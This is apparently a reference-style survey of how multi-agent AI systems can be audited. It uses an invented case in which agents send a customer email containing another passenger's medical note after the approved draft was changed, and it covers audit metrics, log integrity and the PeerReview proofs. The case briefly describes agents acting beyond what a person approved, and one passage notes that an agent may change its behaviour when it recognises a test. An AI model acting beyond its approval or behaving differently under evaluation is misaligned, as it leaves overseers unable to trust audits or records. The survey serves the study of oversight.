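# Auditability of multi-agent AI systems by human and automated auditors

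## What an audit of a multi-agent AI system is

An audit checks recorded evidence against stated criteria and ends in a verdict. A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each running on an AI model, that divide a task among themselves, exchange messages and act through software tools. Such a system is auditable if an authorized outsider, human or machine, can reconstruct what its agents did, compare that with the criteria, and trace each action to whoever was responsible for it.

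In a hypothetical case, an employee of a travel company asks the company's AI system to email a customer about a changed booking. A planner agent has a records agent fetch the booking, a drafting agent write the email and a mail agent send it. The records agent copies the whole booking file, including a medical note about another passenger, into a workspace that all the agents share. The drafting agent writes a harmless email, which the employee approves. The mail agent rejects it because the special assistance field in the company's template is empty. The drafting agent fills the field using the medical note in the shared workspace, and the mail agent sends the new version under the employee's earlier approval. The next day, the customer reports that the email disclosed a stranger's medical condition.

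An auditor asks what happened, whether it was allowed and who was responsible. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask much the same questions about a simpler case, in which a single agent reads the records, drafts the email and sends it. They judge that most deployed systems would not let an investigator answer with confidence. A real investigator would start with only the email, the complaint and whatever records the software happened to keep, whereas an invented example gives the whole story.

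*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based. The auditor applies criteria, which are rules, to evidence, which is recorded material. For the travel company, one criterion might be that a person must approve the exact text of every email to a customer. The auditor then mainly compares the approved draft with the sent text, and finds a violation. If the rule required only that a person approve each customer email at some point before it goes out, the same facts might pass. Without a written rule, the auditor can describe the episode but has no basis for a verdict.

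An agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) treat "agentic" as a matter of degree. They consider software highly agentic if it matches invoices and raises exceptions without approval between the two steps. They think a classifier that scores applications for a person to decide on is much less agentic and needs only a conventional model audit.

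The planner in the example is an orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns work to the others. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) splits that job between an orchestrator, which breaks the goal into tasks, and a delegator, which hands out the tasks and gathers the results. The travel company's planner does both. Delegation means passing on a task along with some authority to do it. A tool call is an agent's request to another piece of software, such as a database query or the command that sends an email. The trace is the time-ordered record of a run, including messages, tool calls, results and, if the system keeps it, the agents' written reasoning. A transcript is the trace of a single agent.

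### Auditability and its neighbours

Nian and colleagues treat auditability as a property of a system and accountability as the goal it serves. The travel company's system is auditable if the approved draft, the sent text and the messages between agents survive in a form that an auditor can trust. Accountability also requires somebody to use these records to determine whether the system broke a rule, and to assign responsibility if it did. A company that keeps excellent records but never examines them therefore has an auditable system without accountability.

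Nian and colleagues say there can be no accountability without auditability. This is nearly true by their definition of accountability. It is less obvious in everyday usage, because the travel company could apologise and compensate the passenger without finding out which agent went wrong. It would have accepted responsibility, but it would not know whether the same thing had happened to other customers.

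Observability is the operator's ability to see a system at work, usually through logs and dashboards. The travel company's dashboard might accurately show that the mail tool ran at 14:02 and returned no error, but this would be almost no help in investigating the complaint. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard can log every prompt and tool name without recording approvals or the caller's identity, or protecting the log against later edits.

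The purpose of monitoring is to intervene during the run. A monitor that scanned outgoing mail for medical terms might have stopped this email, which would have been better than any audit. Once the email has been sent, the monitor is useful to an auditor only for the records it left. Monitoring can also support auditing, since a checkpoint that inspects every email before it is sent is a natural place to record the text, the decision and the approval.

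Explainability concerns why a system behaved as it did. Verma and colleagues hold that an auditor can assess a system for compliance even if nobody can explain its inner workings, though explanations make the job easier. The example supports this, because comparing the approved text with the sent text is enough to determine whether the system broke the exact-text rule, regardless of what happened inside the drafting agent's model. An explanation can also be correct without showing whether the system complied. "The template required assistance information" correctly explains the revision but omits the approval.

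*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks for explanations of an agent's whole course of action rather than a single output, including why it called another agent, involved a person or changed direction after a failure. *The Growing Challenge of Auditing Agentic AI*, from ISACA, a professional body for auditors, leaves open whether a decision tree is enough or whether auditors need the agent's full reasoning. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for reasoning logs that a human reviewer can audit. But Ghanem and Al-Bander put an agent's own narrative at the bottom of their scale of evidence, because the agent could have altered it. An auditor can use written reasoning to decide where to look, but needs other evidence to confirm it.

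### Why several agents are harder to audit than one

When a system has several agents, the record of what happened is split across different places. The mail agent's log shows that the email was sent, the records agent's log contains the database query, and the employee's original request may be in a chat program that neither agent uses. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a payment, where a typical log contains the event "payment executed" but no link to what the user wanted or who approved it. The paper, a working draft rather than a standard, proposes that every participant keep its own records and pass along a shared identifier so that an auditor can later combine the records.

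Handoffs leave a different kind of gap in the audit trail. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B. B runs a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not A's part in starting the task or B's choice of the add-on during the run. At the travel company, a log that names the mail agent as the sender is correct, but that agent only passed on what it received.

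Agents can pass information through shared memory without sending messages. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which agents post plans and results to a common "blackboard", so that one agent's action becomes another's observation. The medical note reached the drafting agent through shared memory, so even a complete log of messages would not show how it got there. The auditor also needs to know which agent wrote each item in the workspace and which agent read it. Nian and colleagues cite work on agents that serve several users through one shared store, where material meant for one user can end up in another user's task even without an attacker.

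An auditor also has to determine what caused the disclosure. The records agent copied too much, the template required a field that this email did not need, the drafting agent filled it with whatever information it had, and the system accepted an approval of one text as approval of another. Correcting any one of these faults would have kept the passenger's condition private, so it is hard to single out one as the cause. Al-Refai and colleagues observe that outcomes in such systems often come from interactions among models, tools, memory and people rather than from isolated decisions. Nian and colleagues accordingly allow responsibility to be represented as a network of agents and links when a single chain is not enough.

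This also limits what an auditor can learn by testing the agents separately. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that an agent may behave differently among other agents than it does alone. At worst, it may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Even if each of the four agents had passed its own tests, this email could still have been sent.

If the mail agent belongs to an outside supplier, the travel company may have no right to its logs, and the supplier may never have seen the approval. Some agents exist only for one small task, and ISACA asks how an organisation can keep track of identities that appear and vanish within minutes. At the least, the records must be stored somewhere that outlasts the agent.

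Dividing a job among agents gives an auditor one advantage, a possible record of the instructions that pass between them. When a single agent does the whole job, the step from "fetch the booking" to "use the medical note" may happen inside one model and leave little trace. A planner that has to instruct a records agent sends it a message, which an auditor can read later if the designers chose to store it.

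### Who the auditors are

The people and programs that might examine the email use the record differently. The developer of the agents needs technical detail to reproduce the fault and repair it. Ghosh and Mittal's list of what agent logs should store suits the developer well because it includes the version of the model behind each agent, the configuration, the random seed where one matters, and the intermediate files that the agents passed to each other.

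The deployer, here the travel company, has to know whether its own rules were followed and how many other customers received such emails. Its internal audit team needs the approvals, each agent's permissions and the text of the policy in force that day. But according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

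An outside investigator has fewer loyalties than an internal one but knows less about the system. *Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI* describes the task as that of an evaluator who was absent during the run and must work out what the agent did, what information it used, which controls were active and where human judgement came in. To make sense of the logs, the investigator first needs to know which agents existed, what each could do, and which could delegate to which. The investigator also needs some assurance that nobody edited the logs after the complaint, and extra access does not provide this if the company under audit controls everything the investigator can see.

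Regulators and the bodies they appoint are likely to care more about the pattern than the single email. They examine design documents and risk procedures as well as logs, sometimes before a product reaches the market. Affected people need much less: the passenger wants to know what the email disclosed, to whom, and how to contest the company's account of it. The full trace would be a poor answer because it also contains the customer's booking.

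Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence by who controls the auditor. The lowest grade is self-review, and the next is review by a second team in the same reporting line. The third is review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is how most third-party algorithm audits work today. The highest grade is review by an auditor whom someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access.

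The auditor may itself be an AI model. In *AI auditing AI*, Shark makes the usual argument that systems now produce more output than people can read, while a program can check millions of items as they appear. He also claims that an AI auditor does not overlook details, but gives no error rates. His own objections are that somebody must audit the auditor, that managers may trust an "AI-certified" product too readily, and that two models with similar training may miss the same problems.

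Ghanem and Al-Bander put the last worry into numbers. Suppose that an agent fails to notice a certain kind of fault with probability *p*, and that its AI auditor fails with the same probability. Let ρ stand for the correlation between their failures. The chance that both miss the fault is then

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.2, the fault escapes both in 4% of cases if there is no correlation, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if it is perfect, which is as often as with no auditor. If every pair of auditors has correlation ρ, adding more of the same kind can never provide more than the equivalent of 1/ρ independent opinions, which is two when ρ is 0.5. The formula does not determine what the correlation is in practice. One cited study found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes.

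A human reviewer avoids the problem of sharing a model with the agents, though people and models may still get the same hard cases wrong. An AI auditor also poses practical risks because it may run on the audited company's machines, hold the company's credentials, or follow instructions in text that an agent's tools return. It needs the same evidence as a human investigator, in a form that a program can parse, and it needs written criteria.

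### From auditing algorithms to designing for audit

Audits of automated decisions are older than AI agents. Verma and colleagues point to a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The investigation reported racial bias against Black defendants. In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission named auditability as part of accountability in its guidelines for trustworthy AI. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which set out a procedure for companies to audit their own algorithms from start to finish. Nian and colleagues class that procedure as an audit of the development process, carried out before release. It mapped who in the organisation was answerable for what, but did not cover programs that hand work to other programs after release.

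Work from 2025 and 2026 argues that auditors cannot make up for a system whose designers did not plan for audits. Verma and colleagues argue that developers must build auditability into their practices. For agents, the reason is that an investigator can only work with evidence that survives. If the travel company's system never stored the approved draft, no one can later determine reliably whether it matched the email. Nian and colleagues therefore want developers to treat auditability as a design requirement alongside accuracy and safety, and they break it down into five properties that a record must have.

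One objection to audits is that better-behaved models will make them less important. Nian and colleagues reply that many failures come from tools, approvals and combinations of agents. The email is an example, since each agent's action was reasonable on its own. The privacy objection is harder to answer. A full audit record of this incident would hold a second copy of the medical note, perhaps for years, and laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible weigh against keeping such a record. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, restricted access and cryptographic techniques that protect a record without exposing it, but they concede that they have not established which of these would leave the record good enough for an audit. They also have not yet carried out a complete audit, from first record to final verdict, on a single deployed system.

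## Conceptual analysis: what the record must contain

A log can be enormous and still lack the one fact that an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues therefore begin with the verdict and work back to the record. They write a defensible verdict as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*),

where *s* is the action under audit, *c* is the context in which it happened, *ν* is the finding that it complied with a stated rule or violated it, *r* is the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* is whatever protects the record from alteration. For the travel company's email, a full verdict might run as follows. The mail agent sent this text (*s*) after rejecting an earlier draft and receiving a revision that nobody had approved (*c*). This violated the rule that a person must approve the exact text (*ν*). The responsibility chain runs from the mail agent through the drafting agent and the planner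 to the employee (*r*), and the company's log carries a signature that an outsider can check (*σ*).

Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record: the action on action recoverability, the context on lifecycle coverage, the compliance finding on policy checkability, the responsible party on responsibility attribution, and the protection on evidence integrity. Nian and colleagues give two metrics for each property, roughly one for whether the evidence exists and one for how good it is.

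### Scoring the record of the email

The metrics are easiest to follow with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose that the run consisted of ten actions, all of them relevant to the company's rules:

1. The planner assigns the lookup to the records agent.
2. The records agent queries the booking database.
3. The records agent copies the booking file into the shared workspace.
4. The planner assigns the writing to the drafting agent.
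5. The drafting agent saves a draft.
6. The employee approves the draft.
7. The planner passes the draft to the mail agent.
8. The mail agent rejects it because a field is empty.
9. The drafting agent fills the field from the medical note.
10. The mail agent sends the new version.

A good log entry has five fields: who acted, what kind of action it was, what it acted on, when it happened, and the content (the text or data that went in or came out). The company's log has an entry for every action except number 9, but none includes the content.

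**Action recoverability** means that an auditor can reconstruct the actions that matter. The action coverage rate is the fraction of relevant actions that left at least one field in the record, here 9/10, or 0.9. A log containing only tool names could therefore score 1. Record fidelity addresses this by averaging, across the recorded actions, the fraction of each action's required fields that survive. All nine entries keep four of five fields, so record fidelity is 0.8. Dividing the 36 surviving fields by the 45 required ones gives the same answer only because every action requires the same number of fields. If one action kept its single required field and another kept one of nine, the average would be 0.56 and the pooled fraction 0.2. Record fidelity excludes the unrecorded action, so a company could raise its score by deleting its worst entries, although this would lower the coverage rate.

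**Lifecycle coverage** concerns the phases of the run, such as approvals, retries and handoffs. Nian and colleagues divide a run into unbroken stretches of steps in the same phase. The email run has six: retrieval (actions 1 to 3), drafting (4 and 5), approval (6), sending (7 and 8), drafting again (9) and sending again (10). A stretch counts as observed if the auditor can infer from the record that it took place and which phase it belonged to. The log lacks action 9 and the content that would show why the mail agent turned down the first draft, so the two attempts at sending look like one. The auditor sees four of the six stretches, which gives a lifecycle phase coverage of 0.67. If the company counted kinds of phase instead of stretches, coverage would be four out of four, or 1, even though the missing stretches are the ones that explain the disclosure. A second metric, gap burden, adds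 up how much happened in the unobserved stretches. Here it is three steps (7, 8 and 9). Actions 7 and 8 are included because, although they are in the log, the auditor cannot tell from the log that they were a separate, failed attempt.

**Policy checkability** means that the record has enough in it for a program to decide whether the system followed a rule. Suppose that the company has four rules:

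- Only the mail agent may email customers.
- A person must approve each customer email before it goes out.
- The text sent must be identical to the text approved.
- No wording from a passenger's medical note may appear in an email to anyone else.

The log is enough to decide the rules on who may send email and on prior approval. The other two rules require the content, which the log lacks, so the structural policy decidability rate is 2/4, or 0.5. Both decidable rules come out as "comply", so an auditor who reported only on those would clear a run that disclosed a stranger's medical condition. The rate also counts every rule equally. Six more rules as easy as the one on who may send email would raise it to 0.8 without making the disclosure any easier to detect. By Nian and colleagues' convention, a company with no rules scores 1. Their companion metric, audit detection latency, is the time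 from a violation until someone could determine it from the record. It is undefined for this email because no one could determine the violation from the record.

**Responsibility attribution** means that an auditor can trace an action from whatever carried it out back to the person who started it. Suppose that the planner attached the employee's request number to the tasks for the records and drafting agents, but not to the task for the mail agent. The chain is complete for actions 1 to 6 and broken for actions 7 to 10, so attribution completeness is 6/10, or 0.6. The denominator includes the unrecorded action, so a missing entry lowers this score although it does not affect record fidelity. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered per action. Actions 2, 3 and 5 each trace back through the planner to the employee and have three links. The planner's first two assignments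 have two links each, the approval and the three recorded actions after it have one each, and the unrecorded action has none. The total is 17 links over ten actions, for an average of 1.7.

**Evidence integrity** has four levels. At level 0, nothing would reveal a change to the record. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them. At level 2, hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) link each entry to the next, so changing one entry breaks the later links. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. The travel company keeps its log in an ordinary database table, which is level 0. If it signed the table after the complaint, the signature would reveal only changes made from then on. The accompanying metric, verification cost, is the time needed to check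 the whole record. It doesn't apply to this table, which has no hashes or signatures to check.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it reaches a threshold on seven of these metrics. They leave the thresholds to be set for each deployment and have no data on how to set them. The thresholds in the table are invented.

| Property | Metric | Result | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate | 0.9 | at least 0.8 | yes |
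| Action recoverability | Record fidelity | 0.8 | at least 0.8 | yes |
| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage | 0.67 | at least 0.8 | no |
| Lifecycle coverage | Gap burden | 3 steps | at most 1 step | no |
| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate | 0.5 | at least 0.8 | no |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness | 0.6 | at least 0.8 | no |
| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength | level 0 | at least level 2 | no |

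A run must meet every threshold, so a good score on one metric cannot offset a bad one on another. Here the auditor can establish only the first part of the verdict, and only barely. The auditor knows that the mail agent sent an email, and the customer can supply its text. The context looks like an approval followed by a routine email. The auditor cannot determine whether the two rules that matter were followed, and can trace responsibility only as far as the mail agent. Nor can the auditor confirm the record's integrity, because somebody at the company could have deleted the entry for action 9 after the complaint, and this would look the same as a logging fault.

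All of these fractions are hard to calculate in a real audit because the auditor doesn't know the denominator. The example stipulates ten actions and six phases, but an auditor with only nine log entries can't tell whether there were nine actions, ten or fifty. The metrics are therefore best suited to tests with a complete reference record for comparison. Nian and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, that their coverage metric does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest explicit markers at the beginning and end of each phase.

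*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires the record to distinguish missing entries from the absence of action. When records are missing, its reconstruction should include every action that might have occurred. In a thousand synthetic workflows, its software never omitted a real action, but listing every conceivable action would also pass that test. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking claims about agent evaluations, has the operator commit to a set of records so that omissions become visible. In a trial on 30 transactions, it could distinguish complete from incomplete evidence, though some gaps require abstaining from a conclusion.

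### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues give each check three possible results: comply, violate, and undecidable (written ⊥). Their Proposition 1 states that a rule is undecidable if some field it requires is missing from the record of every step in the run that could help decide the rule.

The proof is that an auditor can decide the rule only if every field in *F* appears somewhere in the recovered evidence, and one of them does not. Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "required". But it has a consequence that is easy to miss when designing a log. The travel company could record a thousand times as many events in its present format and still be unable to check the exact-text rule. Adding the content field to its nine existing entries, without logging any more events, would raise record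 fidelity to 1 and the decidability rate from 0.5 to 1, and both of the new results would be "violate".

The mail agent may have sent exactly what the employee approved, or the drafting agent may have changed the text before it was sent. If both histories would leave the same log, any method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both, and a definite answer would be wrong for one of them. This limit applies to both human investigators and AI models, and later analysis cannot recover a field that left no trace.

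The converse of Proposition 1 does not hold. Suppose that the log kept the content of the database query but not of the approved draft. The content field would appear somewhere in the evidence, so Proposition 1 would not apply, but the auditor still could not compare the two versions of the email. The log must contain the right field at the right step. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to this with its condition that authorization be bound to arguments, the particular inputs of the action. An approval of a specific text meets this condition, but an approval of "the email to this customer" does not. The paper also lists completeness in addition to integrity, which matters because a company that holds its own signing key could cut entries from a log and sign the shortened version.

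Which fields are required can also depend on the facts. For example, a rule might require that a person approve an email and that its text match the approved version. If nobody approved the email, it broke the rule, and the auditor doesn't need to see the text. An audit procedure that returned ⊥ whenever the content field was missing would overlook this obvious violation.

Older work on privacy law handles such cases more precisely. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011), Garg, Jia and Datta represented an incomplete log as a structure in which each elementary statement is true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and outputs the remaining conditions as a "residual policy". They proved that the algorithm always terminates, and that any later, fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy if and only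 if it satisfies the residual one. For the exact-text rule, the residual policy would be that the approved draft has the same wording as the sent email. If someone at the travel company found the draft in a backup, the auditor could finish the check. A residual policy is more useful to an investigator than a bare ⊥ because it specifies what to look for.

Both approaches assume that somebody knows in advance which fields an audit will need. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that agents may divide the same job differently from one run to the next, and that each division requires different evidence. In the email run, nobody had planned for the drafting agent to revise a text after its approval, so a fixed format for "approval" and "send" entries might not have had a field for the revision. The company would need to check both that the fields were filled in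 and that the record preserved the causal links between the agents' separate logs.

### Are there exactly five properties?

Nian and colleagues claim that their five properties are jointly necessary, and that any proposed sixth is either covered by the five or a constraint on the audit's design. They argue that each property is necessary because it can fail while the others hold. For example, the travel company could sign its log without improving anything else in the table. Given the five-part verdict, this argument is convincing. However, the number of properties depends on how one divides the verdict, and they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

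*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) turns the same list into eight properties. Action recoverability and responsibility attribution are unchanged. Policy checkability is split into two properties, one for the agent's permissions and one for the policy then in force. Lifecycle coverage is also split in two, into what the monitor saw and whether an investigator can return to the point of decision and replay it. The paper adds claim sufficiency and the possibility that the agent recognised it was being tested. It omits evidence integrity, and it treats a missing property as a "bounded gap" rather than a failure of the whole audit. The travel company's log would fail under Nian and colleagues' definition, but under this scheme it would support some claims and not others, which seems a fairer description of the auditor's evidence.

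Replay, which means running a recorded episode again, often with one action changed, is a good test of the claim that five are enough. An auditor might rerun the email job with the assistance field made optional, to see whether the note would still have leaked. This requires the model version, the contents of memory and perhaps a random seed. Record fidelity covers only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect, so a record could score 1 on fidelity and still be impossible to replay. *FAIR-A4* (2026) makes replay a requirement under the name "reusable". For models with random outputs, it proposes storing the chosen action, the random seed and the probabilities of the alternatives.

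FAIR-A4 also has eight properties. Four come from a well-known set of principles for scientific data (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), and the other four are auditable, accountable, actionable and attributable. "Actionable" means that an operator can intervene during the run with a kill switch or a rate limit, so the list covers control of the system as well as the record it leaves. "Accountable" means that each component has a responsible person or organisation. This property could help the travel company identify who is responsible for the template with the compulsory assistance field. In the chain that Nian and colleagues measure, responsibility passes from the mail agent back to the employee who made the request. The template's designer is not on that chain, so attribution could be complete without naming them.

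*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same gap from the organisational side. It proposes a tamper-evident record that links technical events to owners, approvals and waivers over the life of a model. Such a record might contain the decision to release the mail agent with that template. Nian and colleagues rate the proposal highly on integrity but object that it covers the model's life, from training to monitoring, and omits an agent's tool calls and retries. Explaining the email would require both kinds of record.

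An agent's reasons are harder to place in the record. A log entry may read "IP address blocked at 14:03:12", but FAIR-A4 notes that this does not show whether the agent relied on an outdated memory, a wrong result from a tool or bad reasoning. A fuller record would include the agent's written reasoning, along with how it divided up the goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust, risk and security management for multi-agent systems, also recommends logging the agents' step-by-step reasoning and their exchanges with each other. Explainability is one of its pillars, along with the management of models and prompts over time, security, privacy and governance. The RAIDT scheme in *Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI* likewise includes interpretability among its five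 properties, with responsibility, auditability, dependability and traceability.

Nian and colleagues reply that record fidelity largely covers interpretability. This seems right if interpretability means that an auditor can understand the record, but not if it means that an auditor can find out why the agent chose an action. The definition of record fidelity does not require the drafting agent's reason for using the medical note, because that reason had no outward effect beyond the text itself. A better defence of the five would be that a verdict seldom depends on the agent's reason, although a developer would like to know whether the agent considered writing "not applicable" and rejected the idea.

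Auditors can usefully separate the reason for a choice from the authority for it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* holds that evidence must explain why an action was *authorized*, and notes that agents often keep this information in prompts and working context that the system discards when the task ends. The record must include the scope of the employee's approval, though it may not need the drafting agent's motive.

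Nian and colleagues treat privacy as part of the audit's design because it limits how a company may collect and keep evidence but is not part of the verdict. Raza and colleagues make it a pillar, but they aim for a trustworthy system, which is broader than an auditable one, so the two positions are compatible. Careful design may relieve some of the tension between privacy and evidence. In the email example, the company could store a hash of the approved draft and a hash of the sent text. If the hashes differ, the texts differ, and the auditor can establish a violation of the exact-text rule without reading either one. The rule on medical notes is harder to check because the auditor has to search the wording. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) describes a way to audit encrypted logs against formal privacy policies, again with "unknown" as a possible answer.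 But a program can only look for what the policy language can express, and sometimes the company will have to keep the note or accept that the auditor cannot decide whether the rule was broken.

RAIDT scores whether the evidence is ready for review separately from whether the agent's work was correct or safe. This separation is sensible for any of these lists, because even a perfect record of every step of the travel company's disclosure would not have helped the passenger that day.

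### What machine-checkable rules leave out

All the metrics apply to structural rules, which a program can check from the fields in the record. Nian and colleagues contrast one such rule, "tool X requires prior user approval", with a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer. They call the second rule semantic and leave it as an open problem. The company's fourth rule already raises this problem, because it prohibits *wording* from the medical note. If the note had mentioned epilepsy and the drafting agent had written that a fellow passenger "may have seizures during the flight", a search for shared wording might find nothing, and the record would support a verdict of "comply".

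Garg and colleagues' study of the privacy rule of HIPAA, an American law on health data, gives some idea of how much of a real law is structural. They estimated that, of the rule's 84 clauses on the transmission of information, a program could settle every elementary condition in 17 and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In each of the remaining 43, more than a fifth of the conditions needed human judgement. These estimates concern one law that predates AI agents, and a program might be able to settle a larger or smaller share of the conditions in a set of company rules.

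**Intent** is one thing their program could not determine. HIPAA permits a hospital to give the police information about a patient if the hospital believes the patient's death was suspicious. A log may contain someone's statement of a belief, but not the belief itself. The program treats such conditions as "subjective" and leaves them for a person to judge. It is even less clear what would count as an agent's belief or purpose. The agent's written reasoning is at best a lead for an auditor to investigate, however much of it the company records.

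**Fairness** does not show up in a single run, but Nian and colleagues define their metrics for one execution at a time. If the company's agents offered worse alternative flights to passengers with foreign names, each email could still pass all four rules, and an auditor would have to compare thousands of bookings to notice the pattern. The comparison would also require data on the passengers' backgrounds, which the company may have good reasons not to collect.

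**Harm from joint behaviour** is partly detectable with structural rules, because one rule can cover several agents. One of Nian and colleagues' examples prohibits any external network call after access to a certain class of data unless the system has sanitized the data first. This rule would apply regardless of which agent read the data and which made the call, and one like it would have caught the email. But somebody has to anticipate the harm to write the rule, and people use several agents partly because the agents can combine their abilities in ways that nobody specified. Methods for measuring responsibility are also less developed for joint behaviour. When responsibility forms a network rather than a chain, Nian and colleagues give no formula for how completely an auditor has recovered it, and no way to divide it among the agents.

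Structural checks are still useful because they can settle the questions that have mechanical answers and leave the others to people. The danger is that a company will write only rules that can be decided from its log and then report a decidability rate of 1.

### The Auditability Card

To make these properties visible to outsiders, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with AI models. It has one question for each of the five properties and a sixth about missing logs. They give a partial example for Aegis, a program built by members of the same group that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The right-hand column below applies the card to the invented travel company.

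| Question | Aegis | Travel company |
|---|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls with name, arguments, output, time and policy decision | Most actions, without their content |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls; no delegation chains | Retrieval, drafting, approval and sending; no retries or revisions |
| Which rules can a program check? | Configurable structural rules | Who sent an email, and whether an approval came first |
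| What responsibility chain is available? | The immediate executor and session; the chain above it only in part | Complete up to the approval, broken afterwards |
| What protects the record? | Signed and hash-chained entries (level 3) | Nothing (level 0) |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery; depends on outside evidence | The company relies on the customer's copy |

According to the answers for Aegis, it can prove that nobody altered an entry, but it can't always prove which agent started the action. In a multi-agent system, that is often what people want to know.

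Nian and colleagues would like papers that claim an agent is ready for deployment to include the card, and benchmarks to require it. They would also like software frameworks to fill in part of the card automatically from their settings, and marketplaces for agent add-ons to require information on each add-on's origin. The card's main virtue is that it is short. A buyer who read the right-hand column would know before any incident that the company could not check the text of an email against its approval.

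However, a card describes how a system is supposed to keep records, and the company fills it in. The travel company might sincerely write that it logs every action, because nobody had noticed the fault that left action 9 out of the log. RAIDT is closer to the evidence, since its reviewers receive a minimum evidence pack for a particular run and score it from 1 to 5. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* outlines a more direct test. Researchers would plant known violations in runs with complete reference records, delete fields or whole entries, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict or correctly answered "undecidable". The paper only proposes this test. Until someone runs it, one can deduce that the travel company's log is inadequate for the exact-text rule, but not that an auditor with a better log would find the violation.

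## Formal proofs: what a record can establish about cause and blame

A test like the one *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes can show how often auditors succeed on a sample of runs, whereas a proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, including untried ones. Computer scientists proved such results about ordinary networked machines long before companies deployed AI agents, and recent work on agents reuses many of the tools from those proofs.

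### Catching a machine that breaks the protocol

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) deals with networks whose machines belong to owners who do not trust each other. A machine might malfunction, be hacked or run software that its owner has altered. The system was designed to let other machines prove the fault to an outsider, and to let an honest machine refute a false accusation.

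Each machine keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. It links the entries' fingerprints in a hash chain, which is level 2 on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale. The hash of entry *k* is

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *H*(*c*ₖ)),

where *H* is the hash function, *s* is the entry's sequence number, *t* is its type and *c* is its content. Since the formula includes the previous hash, the latest hash fixes the whole log up to that point. The machine also has a private key, with which it can sign a hash. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can produce it.

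When machine A sends a message to machine B, it attaches its latest signed log hash. B acknowledges the message with its own signed hash. Each machine now has proof that the other logged the message. If B later deletes the entry, it can't produce a log that matches the hash it signed.

B could still keep two logs and show a different one to each client. Suppose B has ten units of storage and lends eight to one client and five to another. Each log looks correct, but a correct machine would never have made both loans at once. PeerReview therefore assigns every machine a few witnesses, and the other machines forward B's signed hashes to B's witnesses. The witnesses demand a single log that contains all those hashes, which B does not have.

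The witnesses also replay B's log. They start a clean copy of the software B is supposed to run, feed it the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones. The correct software is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so any difference proves that B is faulty.

Haeberlen and colleagues proved two properties of this design. First, if a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct machine, every correct machine will eventually have proof against the culprit or a faulty accomplice, or will permanently suspect one of them. Second, no correct machine will ever face a valid proof of misbehaviour or permanent suspicion. For these guarantees to hold, each machine or at least one of its witnesses must be honest. Catching every fault requires the number of messages to grow with the square of the number of machines, which limits the network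 to hundreds of machines. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault reduces this to logarithmic growth.

The logs cannot prove every fault. A machine that ignores a message looks the same as one on a slow network, so the others can only suspect it. A weather station that reports a breeze as a gale will pass every check, because its log matches the false reading it sent. The witnesses also check only whether a machine follows the protocol's rules, so it can defeat the protocol's purpose without doing anything they could prove was wrong.

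### A log kept by an untrusted party

PeerReview spreads the log over many machines. A company is more likely to want one central log, and then the auditor has to worry about whether its operator is honest. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that this operator, the logger, is completely untrusted, even though it writes and signs the whole log, so auditors keep it honest by demanding proofs.

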